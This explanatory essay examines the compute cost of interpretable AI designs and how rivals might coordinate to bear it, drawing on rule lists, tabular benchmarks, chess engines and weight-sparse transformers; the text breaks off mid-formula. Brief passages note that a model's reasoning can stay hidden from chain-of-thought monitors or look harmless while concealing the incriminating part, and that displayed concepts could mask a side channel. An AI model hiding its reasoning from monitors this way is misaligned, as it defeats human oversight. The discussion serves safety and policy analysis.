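# Coordinating a capability sacrifice for interpretable AI designs

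## The question and the terms it needs

Developers can build some AI systems to be interpretable, meaning that a person can follow every step from input to output. For hard tasks such as conversation and programming, systems that nobody can follow in this way are usually more capable, or cheaper for the same capability. A developer who chooses the interpretable system anyway makes a capability sacrifice, giving up performance, money or time. Coordinating the sacrifice means getting rival companies or states to make it together, so that the careful ones do not fall behind.

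Governments can face this choice too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo, warns that policymakers may soon have to either deploy very powerful systems they do not understand or slow down and lose their lead. It recommends research funding, testing agreements and a preference for interpretable systems in government purchasing. Companies face milder forms of the choice. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that OpenAI had adopted a more efficient design for its Astra model in which part of the reasoning never appears as text.

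### Why a trained network is hard to read

Almost all of the strongest AI systems are neural networks, and a neural network is a very long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as turning negative values into zero. The final output is a probability for every token that could come next.

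The weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. The model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and a program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made it smaller. The error on a token, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is near 0 for a confident correct guess, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The average over the text is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Researchers commonly use it to compare language models, although it measures how well a model predicts text and only indirectly how useful the model is.

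One arithmetic operation is one FLOP, and the total over a training run is the model's training compute. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute as one of three inputs to progress, along with algorithms and data. More compute reliably gives better models, so it is a natural unit for measuring a capability sacrifice.

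A developer can inspect every weight of its own model and still not understand how the model works. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, observe that neurons, the individual units inside a layer, activate in patterns that match no human concept. One suspected cause is superposition, the hypothesis that an ordinary network is a compressed approximation of a much larger and tidier one, so each neuron has to do several unrelated jobs. Single weights have the same problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes how one weight can take part in many circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out a task) and contribute something different to each. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, add that the mixing of jobs within neurons gets worse as models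 grow, which makes the most capable models the hardest to interpret.

### Three grades of interpretable design

An interpretable design is a system built so that people can see from its own parts how it reaches its outputs, without a separate model to explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that such models are usually "constrained in model form", meaning that the designer rules out most of the functions a network could learn and keeps those that people can follow. Rudin also describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. For language models, it helps to distinguish three grades on this spectrum.

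Under full interpretability, people can read every step. The generalized additive model is a simple case, and Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write it as

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each f is a curve that depends on a single input. Suppose the model predicts the risk of heart disease from age, blood pressure and weight. A doctor can draw the three curves, read one value off each, add them to the constant f₀ and arrive at exactly the model's answer, with nothing left over. No model of this kind can hold a conversation. The nearest thing among language models is the weight-sparse transformer, in which training forces most weights to zero until the remaining connections are few enough to trace, at 100 to 1,000 times the compute by the OpenAI team's own estimate.

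Concept-level interpretability is a weaker requirement. In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder turns the input into scores for a list of named concepts, and a predictor computes the answer from those scores alone. A system for reading X-rays might score "narrowed joint" and "bone spur" and use both scores to make a diagnosis. A doctor can see which concepts drove the diagnosis and can overrule one of them, but the encoder that found the bone spur may be as opaque as any other network. Because the list of concepts never covers everything relevant, a strict bottleneck also loses accuracy. Many designers therefore add a side channel, a second path that carries unnamed information around the concepts. The survey still classifies these hybrids as interpretable designs, though ones that trade some fidelity for capability. That classification seems fair for research but would be dangerous in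 an agreement, because a developer could keep displaying the named concepts while moving most of the computation to the side channel.

In the weakest grade, readable reasoning, people can read only the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while it works. Strictly speaking, this is an opaque design that leaves a readable record. The record is useful because of how the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, moves information. While the model produces a single token, information passes only upward through the layers. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only as written tokens that the model then reads. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, infer that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through the text at some point, and that people can by default understand that text. They caution that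 some reasoning can stay inside the layers, that the text can look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden, and that further training or a new architecture could end this reliance on readable text altogether.

All three grades differ from explaining an opaque model after training, which means studying a finished network with outside tools, for instance by varying its inputs and watching the outputs, or by fitting a simpler model to imitate it. The survey by Gao and colleagues offers a workable test of whether a design is interpretable, which is whether its readable parts are steps in the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Written reasoning passes this test only partly, since some of the computation can bypass it. Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanation on nearly logical grounds. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it. Since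 the explanation does not match perfectly, it must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where.

That argument applies most strongly to imitation models. With some newer methods, researchers intervene directly on a network's inner parts and see what changes. This gives sounder evidence, but about details so fine that researchers struggle to assemble them into an account of the whole network. If they learned to do so reliably, most of the reason for sacrificing capability would disappear. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites an industry projection that this will take five to ten years. It also cites forecasts that human-level systems will arrive well before then. The case for interpretable designs depends heavily on this gap in timing.

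### Measuring the gap, in compute and in time

The capability gap, G, is the number of times more compute an interpretable design needs to match an opaque one:

G = (compute for the interpretable design) / (compute for the opaque design), at equal performance.

If an opaque model reaches some pretraining loss with 10²² FLOP and the interpretable one needs 10²⁴, then G = 100. If G were 1, the interpretable model would need no extra compute. Researchers who compare algorithms already use this kind of ratio and call it compute-equivalent gain.

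Compute ratios are hard to picture, and a developer will probably care more about how far behind it would be. The conversion uses effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms and data. Say that the effective compute of the leading opaque models grows by a factor g each year. A developer who spends a frontier-sized budget on an interpretable design gets the performance of an opaque model with 1/G of that budget. The frontier stood at that level t years ago, where gᵗ = G. Taking logarithms,

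t = log G / log g.

The raw part of g is fairly well known, but the software part is not. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. For software, Anson Ho guesses a factor of 10 a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates between 1 and 50, depending on the models it compares. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute later developers need to reach an existing capability level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) directly estimates the product of the raw and software parts at more than 30 a year. Multiplying Ho's figures by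 5 gives a central g of 50 and a range from 10 to 250.

| Capability gap G | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g = 50 | Lag if g = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 2 months | 6 weeks |
| 10 | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 36 months | 21 months | 15 months |

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of g, a 25-fold disagreement about g changes the lag by a factor of only 2.4. The best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability is GLM-5.3, which *Data Insights* places 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. At g = 50, a G of 7 to 10 would cause the same lag, so some developers already work with a lag of that size.

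The formula understates the interpretable design's disadvantage in two ways. It assumes that both designs improve at the same rate, although nearly all the money and talent go into opaque ones. It also counts only training compute. If the interpretable model also needs more compute for every answer, as weight-sparse transformers do, its users will still need that extra compute long after the lag has passed.

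G depends on the task, among other things. On structured data, where each input already means something (an age, a count of earlier arrests), Rudin finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones, which puts G near 1. Nobody has shown anything similar for general language ability.

It also depends on scale, and the best evidence for this comes from a comparison of two opaque designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The ratio grew because loss falls with compute roughly as a power law, and the LSTM has a smaller exponent. The ratio between two designs stays constant if their exponents are equal,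 but otherwise grows without limit as the target gets harder. Most of the other changes the paper tested gave a constant ratio, so growth isn't inevitable. These were small experiments, and Epoch AI warns against extrapolating them across many orders of magnitude. Still, a G measured on a small interpretable model could badly understate the gap at the frontier, and finding out whether it does requires measuring the slope of the model's loss curve.

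Finally, G depends on the grade. Today it is in the hundreds for a fully interpretable language model, but it looks much smaller for readable reasoning. Kahn cites studies in which the less legible design matched a standard one with 50% to 90% less computing power, which is a G between 2 and 10. A value of G therefore means little without the task, the scale and the grade.

### The alignment tax

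AI safety researchers have an older, broader term for this kind of sacrifice, the alignment tax. It is what developers give up by making an AI system aligned (making it pursue the goals people intend) instead of building an unaligned one. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky came up with the idea and Paul Christiano popularised the name. LessWrong's entry *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. If there is no tax, there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system. If the tax is maximal, alignment destroys all the performance, so the only options are an unaligned system or none. The capability gap is the part of the alignment tax that comes from making the system readable.

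Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* to measure lost performance by the extra compute a model needs at the time of use to make up for it. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%, a factor of 2. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival, though the same factor of 1.1 in training compute would put a developer only about nine days behind at g = 50. He thought a factor of 10 or even 100 could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because those systems would not be competing for customers.

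Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to reduce it, by advancing designs that are easier to align or by making existing designs easier to align. The other is to pay it, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* includes coordination that would allow whole groups to pay. Every reduction in G makes it easier to reach an agreement to bear the rest.

Whether such an agreement is possible depends on three questions. The first is how large the gap is, for the tasks and at the scale that matter. The second is who would bear it: one careful company, every company in a market, or states under a treaty. Much depends on whether the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, or an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. The third is how anyone could check that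 the parties comply. Sengupta and colleagues worry about "explanation theater", convincing accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny and could mislead an auditor. In their survey, Gao and colleagues find no widely accepted measure of interpretability, so an inspector verifying an agreement today would have no agreed standard to apply.

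## Rule-based and learned systems compared: risk scores, chess and large rule bases

Rudin argues, partly from practical examples, that interpretable models can perform as well as opaque ones on structured data, such as tables of records. In the 2018 FICO challenge, a credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and explain it afterwards. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and that one of them won a prize. Rudin had earlier worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models mattered more, because it helped the team find and correct errors in the data. The team's most accurate predictors were simple ones.

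### A three-rule list against COMPAS

The best-known comparison concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its vendor keeps the formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues asked whether a model that anyone could read would predict as well in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017).

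The researchers used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict whether each person would be charged with a new crime within two years. About 46% were, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 54% of the time. The researchers divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

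Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule has to remove at least half a percentage point of error to earn its place. There are far too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS therefore builds lists one rule at a time, and for each unfinished list it calculates the best score that any completion could reach. If a finished list already beats that score, CORELS discards the unfinished one along with everything that could grow from it. When no unfinished lists remain, the winner is provably the best rule list available from the conditions supplied. The most common winner was:

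1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points between test subsets, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either was more accurate. An even shorter list that used only age and earlier offences did about as well.

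The result is weaker evidence about opaque designs than it appears, since COMPAS is hard to read only because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. Angelino and colleagues also ran random forests, support vector machines and boosting, which really are opaque, on the same records, and none of them differed significantly from the rule list. This comparison is more informative, but it still favoured simplicity somewhat, because the researchers left most of these methods on their default settings and gave them only a handful of yes-or-no inputs, which offer a flexible model little to exploit.

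### Why a simple model can be as good

Rudin observes that very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. The set tends to be large when data are limited, because there is too little evidence to distinguish one good model from another. Rudin conjectures that this is why interpretable models are found in so many fields, but does not claim that nature itself is simple.

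Recidivism fits the conjecture well. The best models are right only two times in three, presumably because much of what decides whether somebody is charged again never appears in a court record, so the extra flexibility of an opaque model doesn't help. The same reasoning suggests that interpretable models should struggle when the inputs almost determine the answer and examples are plentiful, because each further detail a model captures then improves its accuracy, and few models will come close to the best.

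The simple model wasn't adopted even though it was just as accurate. Rudin observes that the evidence had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary scores, and that nobody has an obvious way to make money from a model with only three rules. Rudin proposes banning opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would make sellers of opaque models report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Neither rule would require a capability sacrifice, and only some companies would lose revenue, so this is about the easiest possible case for coordination.

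### Newer benchmarks on tabular data

Opaque models for tables have improved a great deal since Rudin was writing in 2018. The best broad comparison is TabArena, a public leaderboard covering 51 datasets. Its strongest well-known interpretable entry is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalized additive model that can also include terms for pairs of inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classes it as interpretable by design. The leaderboard also includes LightGBM, a standard opaque choice in industry, which adds up the outputs of a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

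TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. A lead of 400 points means that one method should beat the other on ten datasets for every one it loses (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The scale fixes a default random forest at 1,000 points. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over all datasets. The table combines the launch figures from *TabArena* (2025) with those that Cheng, Gao and colleagues reported in *TabAbax* at the end of October 2026.

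| Method (tuned, except the 2026 best) | Elo, June 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Improvability, June 2025 | Improvability, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best opaque model | 1,569 | 1,957 | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (opaque) | 1,532 | 1,410 | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| EBM (interpretable) | 1,292 | 1,254 | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| Linear model (interpretable) | 919 | 988 | 30.6% | 33.8% |

Against LightGBM, the EBM's sacrifice is real but modest. A difference of 156 points means that LightGBM should win on about 71% of datasets, usually by a small margin. With default settings the two are level, at 1,184 for LightGBM and 1,192 for the EBM, so the opaque method's advantage appears only once somebody takes the trouble to tune it. (The tuned EBM in the table is also an average of several models, which makes it a little harder to read. A single tuned one scores 1,220.)

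The sacrifice is large when the EBM is compared with the best opaque model, which is rated 703 points higher. That gap implies that the EBM loses on 98% of datasets. In June 2025 the gap was 277 points. Ratings from two leaderboards with different entrants aren't strictly comparable, as the fall in LightGBM's score shows, but the EBM's improvability also worsened over the same period. The change came from tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train once on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table, such a network reads the labelled rows as examples and predicts the rest without further training. The rise of these models counts against the general claim that opaque models gain little accuracy on structured data.

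The gap also depends on the type of task. The EBM trails LightGBM by 114 points on classification, the kind of problem COMPAS addresses, and by 365 on regression, where the answer is a quantity. But TabArena has only 13 regression datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the EBM outranked XGBoost, a close relative of LightGBM, on regression problems from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, though it trailed the foundation model TabPFN. The researchers had used a foundation model to choose which pairs of inputs the EBM should combine. An opaque model can evidently help build an interpretable one, which is one way to narrow the gap.

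Billa and colleagues are more favourable to interpretable models. They regard *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) as strong evidence against the trade-off. Their own comparison of sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets found no stable ranking on classification problems, which is roughly what one would expect if many models were about equally good. They also found that methods which explicitly search for the smallest model take much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". On the 2025 leaderboard, the EBM took about three times as long as LightGBM to tune and train on the same number of rows but made predictions about thirteen times faster, so the developer needs more compute while the user saves some.

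These results are hard to convert into the capability gap G. An additive model can't represent some patterns, however long it trains, because they depend on many inputs at once. If no amount of compute would get the model to the target accuracy, G is infinite. Otherwise, G is close to 1 or a small multiple of 1. A regulator deciding whether to require interpretable models for a particular decision would need to know whether such a model can reach the target accuracy for that decision, which an average over 51 datasets doesn't show.

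### Stockfish and the neural evaluator

Chess provides an unusually clean comparison because a hand-written component and a learned one did the same job inside the same program. Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, has two main parts, a search and an evaluator. The search looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. The evaluator scores how good each position reached by the search is, and the search picks the move that leads to the best score it can force.

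Until 2020, people wrote the evaluator by hand. It added up named terms, such as material, mobility, king safety and passed pawns, and a user could print a table showing how much each term contributed. Volunteers adjusted the weights by running huge numbers of test games. The replacement, NNUE (an efficiently updatable neural network), came from computer shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It is small by modern standards, with about ten million weights, none of them named. Since a move changes only a few pieces, the program can update the first layer's results instead of recalculating them, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor.

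Stockfish's developers merged the NNUE network into the main program on 6 August 2020 and recorded two large tests against the hand-written evaluator. In 60,000 games at 10 seconds a side plus 0.1 seconds per move, the network gained 92.8 ± 2.1 Elo. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads instead of one, it gained 89.5. A lead of 93 Elo corresponds to about 63% of the points in a match. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out that September.

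To turn Elo into compute, let e be the Elo that a program gains when its thinking time doubles. A program that is D points behind needs D/e doublings to catch up, so

G = 2^(D/e).

In tests of strong programs, e is generally between 50 and 100 in very fast games, and lower in slower ones. With D = 93, G is 1.9 if e is 100 and 3.6 if e is 50, so the hand-written evaluator needed very roughly two to four times the thinking time to play as well as the network. Both sides had the same time on the clock in the tests, so this figure already allows for the network's slower evaluation of each position. It doesn't include the compute used to train the network.

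The second test suggests that the ratio grows with scale. Both sides had about sixteen times as much computing as in the first test, and the network's lead shrank by only three points. Extra time adds less strength in slower games, so more of it is needed to close a nearly constant lead. If e fell from 90 in the first test to 50 in the second (values chosen for illustration), G would rise from 2.0 to 3.5.

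A factor of two to four was a large difference in chess. Stockfish had gained about 150 Elo between version 8 in late 2016 and version 11 in early 2020, or a little under 50 a year, so the network gave it roughly two years of normal progress at once. Rivals soon adopted networks too. Komodo, a leading commercial program, released Dragon, a version with an NNUE evaluator, in November 2020, three months after Stockfish's change. The software company ChessBase followed in February 2021 with Fat Fritz 2, which was largely Stockfish with a different network.

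Stockfish kept the hand-written evaluator for another three years, mainly for lopsided positions where speed mattered more than precision. In July 2023 the developers deleted it. They described it as probably the best of its kind, but estimated that removing it would weaken the program by only about 2 Elo and said it made up around a quarter of the code. Version 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first release without it.

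Nobody in computer chess had a strong reason to keep the readable evaluator, because an illegible chess program endangers no one and users cared most about strength. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how developers would behave if safety were at stake. It still shows how fast a readable component can disappear when rivals compete on a single public ranking and can freely copy each other's methods, even though the gap in compute was only a small multiple. Whether a safety concern would be enough to change that is a question for formal models of competition.

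### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the general argument for expecting such outcomes in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. It has three premises:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling, and over decades it falls enormously.
2. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but the benefit levels off, and the added complexity can get in the way of methods that would make better use of computation.
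3. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes that search and learning win in the long run, usually by a wide margin, and cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. He calls this lesson bitter because researchers prefer to build in what they know. He adds that the contents of a mind are too complex to write down, so people should build systems that can discover that complexity.

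Stockfish's history largely supports this. Within months of its arrival, a neural network outperformed the evaluator that experts had spent years refining. Stockfish still relied on human knowledge. The search kept many rules that people had devised, and the developers trained the first networks on scores from Stockfish's own searches, which then used the hand-written evaluator.

The recidivism data go against the argument because premise 3 fails there. Even with unlimited computation, a random forest can't extract information that the records don't contain. The TabArena results are more mixed. Large-scale learning eventually overtook the older methods, as Sutton would predict, but Cheng and colleagues credit most of their model's gains to better artificial training tables and kept its size close to its predecessor's. On regression problems, the better tables alone added 228 Elo. Designing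 them took a lot of human thought about how real data arise, so the knowledge went into the training material instead of the model.

Applying Sutton's argument to interpretable designs also requires the premise that people can read only what people have written, which he doesn't supply. CORELS is a counterexample, because an algorithm found its three rules about age and earlier offences by searching, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. So the bitter lesson is an argument against hand-written systems, and it counts against interpretable ones only indirectly. The indirect effect may still be large, because keeping a model small enough to read also limits how much it can improve with more computation. On a task as complicated as conversation, it could reach that limit very early.

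### Whether large symbolic systems are readable

All of this assumes that rules and named quantities are readable. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes that in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram easy to follow, but the mathematics doesn't use them. If random strings replaced "rain" and "sprinkler", the system would behave the same way, but a reader could no longer tell what it represented. With other labels, the same diagram could describe how exercise and room temperature affect somebody's sleep.

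For Wentworth, interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Labelling a part does not prove that the connection exists. If a diagram has a node called "tree", somebody still has to check that the node responds to trees and to nothing else, just as researchers have to do with a neuron. Wentworth even sees an advantage in neural networks, because nobody wrongly assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

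The argument is weak against the COMPAS rule list, whose terms are age, sex and earlier offences. Clerks record these outside the model, and anyone can look them up. The argument is much stronger against systems that learn their own internal quantities, such as weight-sparse transformers, whose few connections come without labels, and language models like Steerling-8B, which attach names to learned concepts. An inspector of such systems would need to test the labels themselves.

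Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thinks Wentworth is right about large systems but that the title goes too far. If one approach solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and deep learning needs 5,000, the first is plainly easier to interpret. If the first needs a trillion and deep learning needs a quadrillion, the first may still be easier in some technical sense, but nobody can read either. Small symbolic models look readable mainly because they are small, and people usually choose every part by hand. A symbolic system with general intelligence would have to learn billions of unlabelled parts from data.

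Byrnes compares, for example, two image classifiers, a neural network with 100 million weights and a program with five million lines of Python code and a million meaningless variable names. Byrnes grants that the code would be less hard to understand, but only slightly.

A critic replied to Byrnes that code is easier to prove things about than learned weights, because it consists of discrete steps. The critic added that code can be automatically rewritten to be easier for a person to follow without changing its behaviour. Byrnes doubts that either advantage helps enough. The proofs that matter for safety concern what a system will do in the world, and the world isn't part of the formal system used for the proof. Rewriting can remove only needless complexity, and recognising tens of thousands of kinds of object is inherently complicated.

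Byrnes is probably right about general intelligence, but the critic's point still has practical value. An inspector rarely needs proof that a system is safe in every situation. Proving that a program never calls a certain function, or that one input has no effect on a decision, would already help, and this is usually much easier for code than for a large network. Game engines and epidemic simulators also show that very large symbolic models can remain usable even when no single person understands the whole. Their advantage over learned systems is that engineers wrote each part for a purpose and could explain it to the next engineer.

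The distinction between rules and neural networks is therefore a poor basis for an agreement on designs. A developer could comply with a ban on neural networks by shipping millions of lines of machine-generated code that nobody can follow. A better test would count a system's learned parts and how many of them someone has checked to find out what they do.

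## Weight-sparse transformers: a cost of 100 to 1,000 times the compute

The weight-sparse transformer comes closer than any other language model to being made of learned parts that people can count and check. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in November 2025. Nearly all of its weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, and the team could draw some of the circuits in full on a whiteboard. The models were small and trained only on Python code, and they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability.

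### Training and pruning

The design follows GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, with minor changes. Most of the models had 8 layers and handled up to 256 tokens at a time. The team trained them on about 35 billion tokens of Python written by larger OpenAI models. They made 10 billion of these tokens especially simple and repetitive, hoping that clean circuits would appear even in small models.

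Training proceeds as usual, except that after every update the program keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can come back if a later update makes it large enough. The program keeps every weight at first, then gradually lowers the share it keeps over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models. The team can also widen the network without raising the number of nonzero weights, which leaves more room for each concept to have its own neuron.

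The team then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model has to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them with different commands. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. The algorithm gives every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads and writes numbers. It then adjusts the switches to minimise

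(loss on the task) + k × (number of nodes left on),

where k sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. A node that is off stays frozen at its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the text at hand. The team usually required a task loss of 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The nodes still on form the circuit, and the nonzero weights between them are its edges.

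### Closing a string and counting brackets

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. The sparse model's circuit for predicting the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

In the first step, two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quote. One produces a positive number for any quote mark, which makes it a quote detector. The other produces a positive number for a double quote and a negative number for a single one, so it records the type of quote.

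The second step uses attention, which moves information between tokens. Every earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The model compares the query with each key and averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. In this circuit, the key is the quote detector, the value is the quote type and the query is constant. The last token therefore receives the type of the opening quote and almost nothing from the words in between. If the number it receives is positive, a closing double quote becomes more likely, and if it is negative, a closing single quote does.

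Freezing everything outside the circuit barely hurts the model's performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely reduces it. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have only 41 edges in total, 9 of which belong to the circuit. The team is optimistic that someone could have found such a circuit by following the edges, without knowing the task beforehand.

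Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one. When the team tested long nested lists, the model did fail on them, as did dense models (ordinary ones, with almost no zero weights) of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram, because the team used the circuit to predict a mistake that nobody had seen. The circuit is also much messier. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team left out other parts with another 1,217.

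Across the 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Widening it while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss, but the team could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training the same model on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

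### Why scattered zeros are expensive

In principle, a matrix with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 needs a thousandth of the multiplications that a dense one does. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, can't easily take advantage of this. Their fastest circuits, called tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A block can measure 128 by 256, which gives it 32,768 entries, of which about 33 would be nonzero. Since the nonzero weights are scattered, almost no block is empty, and the chip has to fetch and multiply the zeros too.

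The alternative is to use the chip's general-purpose cores, which can skip zeros but are much slower. On NVIDIA's H100, the tensor cores perform about 989 trillion operations a second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Based on arithmetic alone, the general-purpose cores should be faster once fewer than 1 weight in 16 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they are faster only below 1 in 100, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time. GPUs also have a mode for matrices in which two of every four neighbouring entries are zero, but it can at most double the speed, and in the team's tests it usually gained less.

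Purpose-built chips would not remove the penalty. A chip for scattered weights needs extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, and that wiring takes up space that a chip for dense models would use for arithmetic. The team concludes that sparse models of this kind can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency.

During training, each layer needs three matrix multiplications of about the same size: one to compute its output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to work out how each weight should change. The first two involve the sparse weights, so better software could speed them up. The third multiplies two dense matrices, because its results are used to decide which zeroed weights to restore. Even if the first two took no time, training would still take a third as long as before. The team thinks it is feasible to approximate the third step or spread its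 work over many updates.

Other sources of the extra compute look easier to reduce. Many neurons stop contributing during training, and the search for which weights to keep is inefficient. Selecting the largest values is slow with standard software, though the team found a much faster way. The team had left most of these improvements out of training to keep its code easy to change. For that reason, one member has since called the range of 100 to 1,000 quite pessimistic, but still thinks the method is unlikely ever to reach parity. It therefore seems possible to bring G well below 100, but not near 1.

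### Later attempts to cut the cost

Progress since then has been modest. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, released training code that ran about three times faster than OpenAI's in the author's tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes the method as needing substantially more compute and puts the limit of readable models at tens of millions of nonzero weights.

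Developers could avoid most of the extra compute by starting from a finished dense model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention, using further training to remove connections while trying to preserve performance. In GPT-2, the sparse version's circuits overlapped with the original's by only about 40 to 50%, so the extra training had partly reorganised the computation. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to explain the original model. A developer who planned to deploy the sparse version instead could accept the change, but the layers outside attention would remain as hard to read as before.

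A different approach limits how many neurons are active at once and leaves the weights alone. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of the feedforward layers (the layers of neurons between the attention layers) and the number of neurons allowed to be active for each token. The loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

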